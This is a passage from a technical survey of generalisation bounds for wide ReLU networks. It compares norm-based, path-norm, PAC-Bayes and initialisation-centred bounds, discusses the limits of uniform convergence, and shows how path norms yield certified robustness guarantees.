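B‖a‖(‖W − W^0‖_F + ‖W^0‖)/(γ√n) + √(m/n)

up to logarithmic factors. With its constants, the extra term is about 3√(5m/n). For 50,000 examples it passes 1 at about 1,100 units, and at 32,768 units it is 5.4.

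They suspected that this term was an artefact of the proof, and gave a second version that removes it for large m. It roughly replaces the Frobenius norms with √m times the largest value for any single unit. This changes little if all units have moved equally far, but if only one of 1,024 units has moved, the measure of distance is about 12 times larger.

Neyshabur and colleagues also proved a lower bound for W^0 = 0 and one output. For some set of inputs, the Rademacher complexity of the class is at least a constant times (B/√n) Σ_j α_j β_j, so the movement term in the theorem cannot be improved in general. Their inputs are the m coordinate vectors, each repeated n/m times. For each coordinate, the random signs decide whether the hidden weights are zero or a column of a matrix with perpendicular columns and entries of equal size, rescaled by the β_j. As in the later construction by Vardi,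 Shamir and Srebro, ReLU removes cancellations. The result holds even if the spectral norm of W is at most the largest β_j, so it shows for Rademacher complexity the gap that Vardi and colleagues established for the number of examples.

Neyshabur and colleagues compared the bounds by calculating each one with all its constants, setting γ at the 5th percentile of the training margins. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, theirs was the only bound that kept decreasing with width, up to networks of about 100 million weights. On CIFAR-10 it was also smaller than the VC-dimension bound once the width exceeded 1,024. They report similar behaviour on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The experiments therefore support using distance from initialisation to rank networks of different widths. But all the bounds were far above 1, so they give no guarantee about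 the test error of any network.

### Removing the term that grows with width

A different complexity measure removes √(m/n). Daniely and Granot (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, count the bits needed to describe a function approximately. The description is random, but it must be right on average and have variance at most 1 at each input. Averaging k independent descriptions reduces the variance to 1/k and takes k times as many bits, so an accuracy of ε takes 1/ε² times as many. If b bits are enough for every function in a class, then about 2^(b/ε²) functions are enough to approximate the whole class on any sample. Uniform convergence to within ε then requires on the order of b/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

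The number of bits depends mainly on the norm of the weights. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with Frobenius norm 10, applied to inputs of length at most 1, Daniely and Granot's formula gives about 10,000 bits, or one bit for every hundred entries. If the initial matrix is fixed in advance, the description only needs to cover the trained matrix's difference from it.

Their main theorem covers networks of any depth with d units per layer and inputs whose entries lie between −1 and 1. If the spectral norms are bounded and each layer is within Frobenius distance R of its initial matrix, learning takes on the order of dR²/ε² examples, ignoring depth and logarithmic factors. Such inputs can have length √d, so the factor d is B². The (1,2)-norm bound gives d²R²/ε² for the same class. A standard random matrix has a Frobenius norm of about √d, so if R is measured from zero, even the better bound requires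 about as many examples as the network has weights. R² can be much smaller than d when R is measured from initialisation, and the bound then requires fewer examples than there are weights.

The 2019 proof applies to the sigmoid and to the smoothed ReLU ln(1 + e^z), but not to ReLU. Daniely and Granot's later paper, *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks* (2022), deals with two-layer networks and any Lipschitz activation function that acts on each unit separately. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, restate its bound as

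B‖a‖(‖W^0‖ + ‖W − W^0‖_F)/√n

up to logarithmic factors, which is the 2018 bound at γ = 1 without √(m/n). The restriction to separate units matters. *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks* constructs a 4-Lipschitz function of all hidden units jointly for which every labelling of a sample has a weight matrix that produces it, with the same Frobenius norm each time.

Magen and Shamir's *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* reaches a bound without explicit dependence on width by assuming a smooth activation function. If the function's slope is at most 1 and changes at a rate of at most μ, the term in the bound for how far the hidden weights move is proportional to 1 + μ. ReLU has no finite μ because its slope jumps at zero. The smoothed version ln(1 + e^(rz))/r stays within 0.01 of ReLU if r is about 69, but μ is then about 17, which makes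 the movement term about 18 times as large as it would be with μ = 0.

### The path norm of the distance from initialisation

Lei and Xie replace the Frobenius distance with a path norm measured from the initial weights:

D = |a_1|‖w_1 − w_1^0‖ + … + |a_m|‖w_m − w_m^0‖

The sum D also appears in the unit-by-unit theorem of 2018, with limits in place of the actual values. Extending that theorem's bound to all networks turned the sum into a product of Frobenius norms. Like the ordinary path norm, D is never larger than the corresponding Frobenius product, ‖a‖‖W − W^0‖_F. D is smaller than this product by a factor of √m if every output weight is 1/√m and only one unit has moved. For an input x, D‖x‖ bounds how much the movement of the hidden weights has changed the output, but a bound on the Lipschitz constant must also account for the initial weights.

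Suppose ‖a‖ is at most A and ‖W − W^0‖_F is at most R, and let D now stand for the largest path norm of the distance in the class. For ReLU and one output, the theorem gives

R(F) ≤ AH/√n + (4.24 + cs) DB/√n

Here H is the root-mean-square length, over the training inputs, of the vector of initial hidden outputs ReLU(w_j^0·x). The number s lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 if all inputs lie on a line through the origin and 1/√d if they spread evenly over all directions. The factor c grows with the square root of ln m, from about 7.8 at 64 hidden units to 11.5 at 262,144.

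The proof separates the initial outputs of the hidden units from the changes to them:

f(x) = sum of a_j ReLU(w_j^0·x) + sum of a_j [ReLU(w_j·x) − ReLU(w_j^0·x)]

The first sum is a linear function of a with fixed features, which gives the term AH/√n. For the second sum, the proof sets a threshold τ = D/(A√m) and splits the units into those that moved at most τ and those that moved farther.

For the units that moved little, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of √5 × √m × τA × B/√n. The choice of τ cancels the factor √m, which would otherwise make the bound grow with m, and leaves √5 DB/√n.

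For the units that moved far, the proof divides each change by the distance moved and multiplies the output weight by the same distance. The rescaled output weights add up to at most D, so it is enough to bound the largest correlation of any one unit's rescaled change. The contraction lemma cannot be used if the divisor varies freely, so the proof groups the possible weight vectors by distance, from τ to 2τ, from 2τ to 4τ and so on up to R. Within each group, the divisor varies by at most a factor of two. The threshold τ keeps the number of groups finite, and at 262,144 units there are 10 groups per unit. Taking the largest value over all units and groups adds only a term that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the total number of groups, and c comes from this term.

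To apply the theorem to a trained network, Lei and Xie need to cover the possible values of only three numbers, A, R and D, instead of 2m separate limits. This replaces a √(m/n) term with a logarithmic one. The table compares the main terms for B = γ = 1, omitting constants, logarithms and the common factor 1/√n.

| Bound | Main terms | Activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | ‖a‖(‖W^0‖ + ‖W − W^0‖_F) + √m | ReLU |
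| *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* | 1 + ‖a‖(‖W^0‖ + (1 + μ)(1 + ‖W^0‖)‖W − W^0‖_F) | Smooth |
| *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks* | ‖a‖(‖W^0‖ + ‖W − W^0‖_F) | Any Lipschitz function |
| Lei and Xie | ‖a‖H + D | Any Lipschitz function |

H is never larger than ‖W^0‖ here, so the last bound has the smallest main terms, but width can still affect it through H. Lei and Xie say that the corresponding term does not grow with m under Kaiming initialisation, which is true if the variance of the hidden weights is proportional to 1/m. With the more usual variance of 2/d and inputs of length 1, H is about √(m/d), which is 16 for d = 1,024 and 262,144 units. Only the part of the bound that concerns movement then depends logarithmically on width.

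Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the complexity of the class with limits A and R. Let r be the length of the shortest initial weight vector. If R is at least r, then for inputs of length B the complexity is at least

(R − r)AB/(5.66√n) + AH/(2.83√n)

The first part comes from networks in which all the output weight is on the unit with the shortest initial vector, and that vector moves the full allowed distance R. The second comes from networks in which the hidden weights stay at their initial values and only a varies. The largest D in this class is RA, so the upper bound has the same two parts.

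The paper's abstract describes the match as tight up to a constant, while the conclusion and the text before the theorem describe it as tight up to a logarithmic factor. The second description is correct, because the upper bound contains c and the lower bound does not. At 262,144 units, with s = 1 and R much larger than r, the movement terms differ by a factor of about 90. The condition R ≥ r also excludes some networks that motivate the theory. With hidden weights of variance 2/d, r is close to √2, and the lower bound does not apply if the whole hidden layer has moved less than that.

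### Values below 1 on trained networks

Lei and Xie computed the bounds for ReLU networks on two binary tasks, with five random seeds for each task. The images in both tasks had 1,024 input values and were scaled to length 1.

| | MNIST, digit 1 against 7 | CIFAR-10, airplane against automobile |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 13,007 | 10,000 |
| Hidden units | 64 to 262,144 | 64 to 131,072 |
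| Longest training | 20 passes | 50 passes |

Training stopped early if the training error fell below 0.1. D stayed much smaller than the ordinary path norm and changed little with width. With all constants included, their bound on the generalisation gap was below 1 in every setting, even for the widest MNIST network, which has about 268 million hidden weights. No other bound in the comparison was below 1 in every setting. The comparison included the ordinary path-norm bound, the 2018 bound, and Magen and Shamir's bound without its smoothness parameter, which is not finite for ReLU. It left out the description-length bound because its constants are hard to track.

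Some of the other bounds may still be below 1 for narrow networks. With the variances 2/d and 2/m, for example, the path norm of a network with 64 units is about 13 at initialisation, which makes the main term of the ordinary path-norm bound about 0.5 for 13,007 examples.

A value below 1 is also a low standard for a binary task, because random guessing gives an error of 0.5. The bound on the gap plus the training loss must be below 0.5 to show that the network does better than chance. The formula that Lei and Xie evaluate cannot come close to zero at these sample sizes. The proof rounds the three norms up to whole numbers, which puts D + 1 in the formula in place of D, so the movement term is at least 8.5/√n even if no hidden weight has moved. That is 0.07 for the MNIST task, and up to 0.28 for the widest network if s is close to 1. A finer grid of values would reduce this part. Without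 one, bringing the term down to 0.01 would take more than 700,000 examples, and a simple task such as telling 1 from 7 may well have a test error below 0.01.

The theorem covers more than two classes, but D then adds up the weights of all outputs, and the term with H grows with the square root of the number of classes. The experiments do not measure the bound in that case. Training was also short. With batches of 256 examples, 20 passes through the MNIST task take about 1,000 updates, and 50 passes through the CIFAR-10 task take about 2,000. The 2018 experiments ran until the cross-entropy loss was 0.01, for up to 1,000 passes. Longer training can move the weights farther, so the bound might not stay below 1 for networks trained to that loss.

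## Tests of whether the bounds explain low test error

A held-out test set measures test error far more precisely than any of these bounds. With 10,000 held-out examples and an error of a few per cent, the estimate is accurate to within about half a percentage point. However, *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a measurement gives little insight into why the network generalises. A bound may give that insight, but only if it rises and falls roughly with the test error when the data, the network or the training method changes.

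### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how bounds change with the number of training examples, n. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST until 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. For deep networks with 1,024 units per layer, updated on one example at a time, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the 2017 bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a related bound grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, using 16 times as many examples would reduce the test error by about 70 per cent and increase the bounds more than sixfold.

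The weight norms cause this growth. The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Measuring distance from another fixed point would not help much, because two networks trained from the same initial weights on independent samples also ended up farther apart as n grew.

The bounds behaved better for a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units. For this network, Nagarajan and Kolter also included the 2018 bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, without its √(m/n) term. All the bounds were almost flat. The fastest-falling one decreased as n^(−0.066), while the test error fell as n^(−0.35). With 16 times as many examples, that bound falls by 17 per cent and the test error by 62 per cent. The formulas contain a factor 1/√n and the margin was fixed at 10, so the norms in that bound must have grown at about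 n^0.43, cancelling most of the benefit of the extra data.

These rates depend on the training method. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds for deep networks fell as n^(−0.23), still more slowly than the test error, which fell as n^(−0.44). With 16,384 training examples, switching from large to small batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, although the test error fell slightly.

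### A misclassified copy of the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that in some tasks, replacing the norms with any other measure of complexity would not fix this growth, because uniform convergence itself fails.

Their main example for ReLU networks is a task with 1,000 input dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1, both centred at the origin. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then made a copy of the training set by moving every point along its radius to the other sphere and giving it that sphere's label. The trained network misclassified every point in the copy, even though the labels are correct and the copy has the same distribution as a fresh sample, because the points are uniform on both spheres.

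To see why this defeats uniform convergence, consider the smallest class one could use, which contains only the networks that training actually produces. A uniform guarantee with failure probability δ may exclude some samples, with total probability at most δ. For all other samples, and all networks trained on them, the error on the sample has to be close to the test error. Now draw a training set S and make its copy S′. Suppose each of these statements fails with probability less than 1/4:

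1. The guarantee does not exclude S.
2. The guarantee does not exclude S′. (S′ has the same distribution as S, so this is as likely as the first statement.)
3. The network trained on S has a test error of at most some small η.
4. The same network misclassifies all of S′.

Then all four hold at once for some S. The network's test error is at most η but its error on S′ is 1, so the bound cannot be less than 1 − η. The same limit applies to a bound that gives a different value for each network.

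A simpler example can be calculated in full. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a much larger number d of noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and each noise coordinate is normal with mean 0 and variance 32/d. Nagarajan and Kolter train a linear classifier from zero with one gradient step per example. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the y_i z_i, where z_i is the noise in example i. On any input, the signal contributes 4y to the output. The noise weights include each training example's own noise, which adds about 32 to that example's margin. On a new example, the noise contributes only a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/d).

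| Input (for d = 1,000n) | Signal | Noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about +32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | about ±1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The test error is about 4 in 100,000, but the classifier misclassifies every point in the negated copy. A norm bound also does poorly here, because its complexity term for linear functions is about 1.9 for every n. This follows from a weight vector of length 6√n, inputs of length about 5.7, and γ = 36.

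Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge a gap in their argument. The error on the copy is higher than the test error, but a generalisation bound only has to rule out a test error higher than the error on the sample. Their result therefore applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference in both directions. The Rademacher bounds are two-sided, even though the margin theorem states only one direction, because flipping all the random signs leaves the complexity unchanged. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their result is also limited to particular tasks. Uniform convergence cannot fail this badly on Lei and Xie's two image tasks, because they used it to obtain their values below 1.

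### Copies and adversarial examples

The copied points on the spheres resemble adversarial examples in some ways. The network misclassifies them although its test error is low, and they are only 0.1 away from points it classifies correctly. Random test inputs are unlikely to fall near the copied points, because the positions of these points depend on the training set.

But here the true label changes while the network's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of an adversarial perturbation. The network is too stable along the radius. The midpoint between a training point and its copy is 0.05 from both, so no classifier can be robust on both spheres at a perturbation radius of 0.05 or more. The copy lies beyond that limit, and the experiment does not measure robust error within it. In the linear example, the negated copy is about 11 away from the original, twice the length of the input,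 so it is not a small perturbation.

### Bounds on a simpler network nearby

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with only a few weights and a good generalisation bound. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that this bound does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises, and that no uniform bound can be extended to the original classifier.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept this and use uniform convergence only for the simpler classifier, which they call a surrogate. The average generalisation gap of the original is the sum of three averages:

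- the test error of the original minus that of the surrogate,
- the generalisation gap of the surrogate,
- the training error of the surrogate minus that of the original.

In the linear example, the test errors of the original classifier and the surrogate differ by about 4 in 100,000. The gap between the surrogate's training and test errors is small because the surrogate has few weights, and the difference between the two classifiers' training errors is zero because both fit the training set. The sum of these three terms explains the low test error. However, the estimate of the first term relied on knowing the distribution of the noise. For a network trained on photographs, one would need another way to show that the original and the surrogate have similar test errors.

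Negrea and colleagues apply this approach to linear regression with more features than examples. Their surrogate is the smallest-norm solution that fits the training labels with their noise removed. They also study a classification example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, in which discarding a few bits of information about the training set restores uniform convergence. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that such replies need either a surrogate or a restricted problem, and that tight bounds for modern networks on real data are still missing.

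A surrogate that explains the test error may be more robust than the network it replaces. In the linear example, both classifiers have a margin of about 4 on a typical new input, but the original's weight vector has length 6√n and the surrogate's has length 2√n. The original's decision boundary is therefore about 0.67/√n from the input, a third as far as the surrogate's, which is about 2/√n away.

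### Correlations across thousands of networks

Another way to test a measure is to train many networks and check whether those with larger values of it also have larger generalisation gaps. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three possible values each: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped training each network at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 so that differences in training loss would not account for the results.

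They compared rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of network pairs that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one. For a second score, they varied one setting at a time and averaged the coefficients over the seven settings, so that a measure that tracks only depth, for instance, cannot score well.

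| Measure | All pairs | Average over settings | Changes in width only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.269 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.178 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.170 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.166 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.240 |

Sharpness measures how much the training error rises under small changes to the weights. The path norm was the best of the norms and put about 69 per cent of pairs in the right order. Much of this came from depth, where its coefficient was 0.934. Over the other six settings, which unlike depth also apply to two-layer networks, the coefficient averaged only about 0.21.

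The distance from initialisation predicted the generalisation gap worse than chance, including when the width changed. Neyshabur and colleagues had found in 2018 that both the distance and the test error fall with width in two-layer networks. Jiang and colleagues used deeper convolutional networks and only three widths, so both findings can be right. The distance failed most when dropout (−0.833) or the learning rate (−0.718) changed. Higher values of either usually reduce the generalisation gap, but in these experiments the weights also moved farther. Nagarajan and Kolter's batch-size experiment shows the same pattern.

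Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages can hide complete failures. They therefore judged each of 24 measures by its worst result over a family of experiments, using more than 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. No measure did better than chance by this standard, because each one always predicted the wrong direction under some change of settings. Most measures did well when the size of the training set changed. This is compatible with Nagarajan and Kolter's results for larger batches, since a bound can fall too slowly and still move in the right direction. All measures had trouble with changes in width and depth.

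Dziugaite and colleagues found that norms did better than other measures when only the learning rate changed, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that sharpness did far better in that case. The two studies used different networks and criteria, so neither establishes which measure is better. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) repeated the comparison on medical images and found path-based and flatness-based measures the most robust and Frobenius norms the least.

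More recent experiments are less favourable to the path norm. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing, with between 100 and 50,000 examples. Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm fell steadily from about 100,000 as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. When Adam's learning rate was cut by a factor of ten, the path norm was again above 100,000 for small training sets and fell by four orders of magnitude as they grew. The test error hardly changed between the three versions, but the path norms still differed after being divided by the margin.

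Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set. The bound was non-vacuous, ranked three image datasets correctly by difficulty, and followed the fall in test error as n grew. Because it does not use the trained weights, it cannot reflect the effect of the optimiser or of learned features, and it gives no information about the trained network's Lipschitz constant.

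### PAC-Bayes bounds for randomised networks

The first non-vacuous values for networks with many more weights than training examples came from Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. Their bounds apply to a randomised network, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q for each prediction. A second distribution P, the prior, has to be fixed before seeing the data. The PAC-Bayes theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

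kl(training error of Q, test error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q, P) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)

where KL(Q, P) is the relative entropy, a measure of how far Q is from P, and kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the same measure for two error rates. Randomising helps if the trained weights lie in a large region of weights that fit the data nearly as well, because Q can then be broad and stay closer to P.

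Dziugaite and Roy trained ReLU networks to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images. They centred P on the random initial weights, which gave much better bounds than centring it on zero. They then adjusted the mean and the variances of Q by gradient descent to make the bound as small as possible. The results for one hidden layer were:

| | 600 units | 1,200 units | 600 units, random labels |
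|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 471,000 | 943,000 | 472,000 |
| Test error, trained network | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.508 |
| Test error, randomised network | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.503 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.161 | 0.179 | 1.352 |

For 600 units, KL(Q, P) is 5,144, so the right-hand side of the theorem is about 0.094. The randomised network has a training error of 0.028, and the largest test error consistent with these two numbers is 0.161. This is well below the 0.5 of random guessing, though nearly five times the actual error. Doubling the width raised the bound only slightly, and on random labels the bound was vacuous, as it should be. But the guarantee applies only to the randomised network, not the one that training produced.

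Dziugaite and Roy compared this with a bound based on the l1 path norm. That bound is already vacuous at the usual initial weights. With their initial standard deviation of 0.04, the l1 path norm of a 600-unit network starts at about 390, and the complexity term is about 36 for γ = 1. They therefore retrained the same architecture from initial weights 400 times smaller. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below chance. The margins grew during training, but the path norm grew faster. Strong penalties on the path norm brought the bound below 1 but not below 0.5, and left training errors of about 20 and 30 per cent.

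The comparison does not isolate the effect of randomisation, because the path norm measures the weights relative to zero, while the PAC-Bayes bound measures them relative to initialisation.

### No bound is tight for all data

Jiang and colleagues' title implies that a good measure exists. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, when the class is large compared with the training set, no single formula can be close to the true test error for every training algorithm and every distribution.

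A class with VC dimension v can label some set of v inputs in every way. If coin flips decide the labels of these inputs and n ≤ v/2 training examples are drawn from them, a network that fits the examples could come from either of two algorithms. One happens to favour exactly the right labelling, so the network's test error is zero. The other fits the examples and guesses the rest. In the second case, at least half of the inputs are not in the training set and the network is wrong on about half of those, so its test error is about 1/4 or more. The network and the training set look the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only them must misstate the test error by about 1/8 or more in one case. With v = 3 million and n = 50,000, this minimum rises to about 1/4.

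Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers bounds based on the path norm, Frobenius norm and spectral norm, but they acknowledge that others may disagree. Because the labels in the proof have no relation to the inputs, the theorem does not rule out a bound that is tight on natural images and useless on random labels.

Letting the formula depend on the training algorithm only partly helps. Suppose an algorithm favours some functions and finds the true function whenever it is among them. If the training set is small, a true function outside this group can match a favoured one on every training example. The algorithm then returns the favoured function, which is wrong on other inputs, and the training set can't reveal the mistake. Gastpar and colleagues show that, for a class of linear functions in modular arithmetic with 11 labels, any estimate of such an algorithm's test error is off by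 about 0.45 with probability above 0.4 for some distributions in the class.

They recommend stating, for every new bound for overparameterised networks, either the distributions for which it is tight or the properties of the training algorithm that make it tight. The path-norm and distance bounds are stated without either, since they hold for any data and any training method. Their size depends on the norms that training produces on the data.

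## From a margin to a guarantee against perturbation

The margin theorem bounds the test error on unperturbed inputs. When the complexity term depends on the path norm P, a slightly modified version of the theorem also bounds the robust test error, because P limits how fast the output can change with the input.

### The path norm bounds the Lipschitz constant

If the input moves from x to x′, the value w_j·x changes by at most ‖w_j‖‖x − x′‖. ReLU never increases this change, and the output weight multiplies it by |a_j|. Adding up the units gives

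|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ (|a_1|‖w_1‖ + … + |a_m|‖w_m‖) ‖x − x′‖ = P ‖x − x′‖

so L ≤ P. A perturbation of l2 size at most ε therefore lowers the margin by at most εP, and the robust error at radius ε is at most the share of new inputs with a margin of εP or less.

No attacker appears in that share, so the usual proof applies to it. Move the ramp loss to the right by εP, so that it equals 1 up to a margin of εP and reaches 0 at εP + γ. The ramp is as steep as before, which leaves the complexity term unchanged. For P, γ and ε chosen before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network with path norm at most P satisfies

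robust test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below εP + γ, plus 4PB/(γ√n) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

This argument doesn't require bounding the complexity of the robust loss class, because the Lipschitz bound replaces the robust loss with an ordinary loss at a higher threshold. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) combines the same two steps for a different kind of network. The network's units compute l-infinity distances, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction. The paper's capacity bound uses the VC dimension of an equivalent ReLU network.

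For inputs of length at most B = 1, a path norm of P = 5, n = 50,000 examples, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the capacity term is 4 × 5/(0.5 × 223.6), or about 0.18. The threshold εP + γ is 1, so the first term is zero if every training margin is at least 1. In that case, with a confidence term of 0.022 for δ = 0.01, at most about 20 per cent of new inputs can be vulnerable to perturbations of size 0.1.

The same network gives different guarantees at other radii. If all training margins are at least 1, the best choice is γ = 1 − 5ε:

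| Radius ε | γ | Capacity term | Bound on robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 14% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 20% |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 38% |
| 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 92% |

Every training point here is safe up to a radius of 1/5 = 0.2, but the guarantee for new points extends only to a smaller radius. Keeping the capacity term at its value for ε = 0 would require four times as many examples at ε = 0.1 and a hundred times as many at ε = 0.18.

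If P is known only after training, the bound can be extended to P = 1, 2, 3 and so on in the usual way, which raises the confidence term at P = 5 only from 0.022 to about 0.028. The size of P is a more serious obstacle, because with the usual random initial weights the path norm is already above 5 at about ten hidden units.

The inequality L ≤ P may also be very loose, as it is for network A in the earlier comparison of norms. If we also fix a limit on L in advance, the threshold becomes εL + γ, and P appears only in the capacity term. In the worked example, limiting L to 1 would lower the required training margin from 1 to 0.6.

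### What a non-vacuous bound implies

Suppose every training margin is at least γ. The capacity term of the ordinary bound is below 1 only if γ/P > 4B/√n. Since L ≤ P, every training point then has a radius γ/L above 4B/√n. For 50,000 examples, this threshold is about 1.8 per cent of B, the limit on the length of the inputs. If the capacity term is below 0.1, the radius is above about 18 per cent of B.

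A similar conclusion holds when some margins fall short of γ. Let r_i be the distance from x_i to the nearest input with a wrong prediction, or zero if the network already gets x_i wrong. The margin at x_i is at most P r_i, so the ramp loss there is at least 1 − P r_i/γ. Averaging over the sample and adding the capacity term gives

training ramp loss + 4PB/(γ√n) ≥ 1 + (P/γ)(4B/√n − average of r_i)

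For every choice of γ, the left side is below 1 only if the average distance to a wrong prediction exceeds 4B/√n. A non-vacuous path-norm bound therefore guarantees some robustness, at least on the training set.

The average distance implied by a non-vacuous bound shrinks as the training set grows. With five million examples, it is only 0.18 per cent of B. For MNIST, with 60,000 examples and pixel values between 0 and 1, B is at most 28 and the implied distance is at most about 0.46. For comparison, *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) shows a test image of a 1 for which perturbations of length 1.1 to 1.2 changed the answers of two two-layer networks trained with ordinary regularisation.

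The l1 path norm gives a stronger result for l-infinity perturbations. It bounds the l-infinity Lipschitz constant in the same way, and its complexity bound has 4√(2 ln(2d+2)/n) in place of 4B/√n when every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1. For 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, this factor is about 0.075, or 19/255. The l1 path-norm bound must therefore be vacuous if an attack that changes each pixel by at most 8/255 succeeds on every training image.

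This is one possible reason path-norm bounds fail on ordinary networks. As Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) write in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, the accuracy of these networks drops to nearly zero under small adversarial perturbations. Another possible reason is that redundant units can raise the path norm without making the function steeper.

### Bounds centred on the initial weights

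Lei and Xie's bounds were below 1 on wide trained networks, but they don't imply a robustness radius. They depend on how far the weights are from their initial values, while the Lipschitz constant needed for a radius depends on the weights themselves.

On each linear piece, the gradient of f is the sum of a_j w_j over the units that are on. Splitting each w_j into its initial value and its movement gives

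L ≤ ‖a‖‖W^0‖ + D

where D is the path norm of the distance from initialisation. The complexity bound also contains D, but the initial weights enter it as ‖a‖H. H is the root-mean-square length of the initial hidden outputs on the training inputs, so it reflects only directions in which the data lie. The spectral norm ‖W^0‖ covers every direction, and so does an attacker.

A network with two inputs and three hidden units shows how far apart these can be. Let every input be (0, y), where y = ±1 is the label and both labels are equally common. Let the initial hidden weights be (0, 1), (0, −1) and (K, 0) for some large K, and suppose that training leaves them there and sets the output weights to 1, −1 and −1. Then

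f(x) = x_2 − K ReLU(x_1)

The network has a margin of 1 on every example. For every K, D is 0, H is 1 and ‖a‖ is √3. For the class with these fixed hidden weights and ‖a‖ ≤ √3, the margin theorem with 50,000 examples guarantees a test error of at most about 4 per cent. But the decision boundary is only about 1/K away from (0, 1). With K = 1,000, a perturbation of 0.002 is enough to change the answer on every positive example, so the robust error is 50 per cent. The data never activate the third unit, so it does not affect the bound, but it would count towards the ordinary path norm, which would be 1,002.

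Random initial weights have no such extreme direction, and the difference is smaller. With 1,024 inputs of total length 1 and hidden weights of variance 2/d, ‖W^0‖ is about seven times H at 64 hidden units and 1.5 times H at 262,144. This agrees with Lei and Xie's measurements on MNIST, where the term with H was smaller than the corresponding spectral term at every width, and significantly smaller for narrow networks.

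The guaranteed radius may still be small. If the output weights keep their usual initial length of about √2, then ‖a‖‖W^0‖ is about 34 for the widest network. A margin of 1 then guarantees a radius of at most 0.03, even if the hidden weights have not moved. The true Lipschitz constant may be much lower than 34, but that cannot be inferred from a bound on the generalisation gap.

### Certifying held-out examples

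Bounding the robust error of one trained network doesn't require a capacity bound. It can be done with N labelled examples not used in training. For each one, we check that the prediction is right and try to prove that no perturbation of size ε changes it. Brau and colleagues call the share of examples that pass both checks the certified robust accuracy. It can't exceed the true robust accuracy on these examples, since a failed proof counts as an error even if the network is robust at that point.

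The network is fixed before this test, so the N results are independent and Hoeffding's inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

robust test error ≤ share of held-out examples without a certificate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

For N = 10,000 and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. In the worked example with P = 5, reducing the capacity term to this value would take about 10.7 million training examples. The held-out test also works for networks of any depth and width, and for any training method.

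If someone tests several networks and reports the best, the margin of error must account for that selection. For 100 networks, dividing δ by 100 raises the margin of error to about 1.9 points. The same problem arises if the held-out examples were used to choose a learning rate or a penalty.

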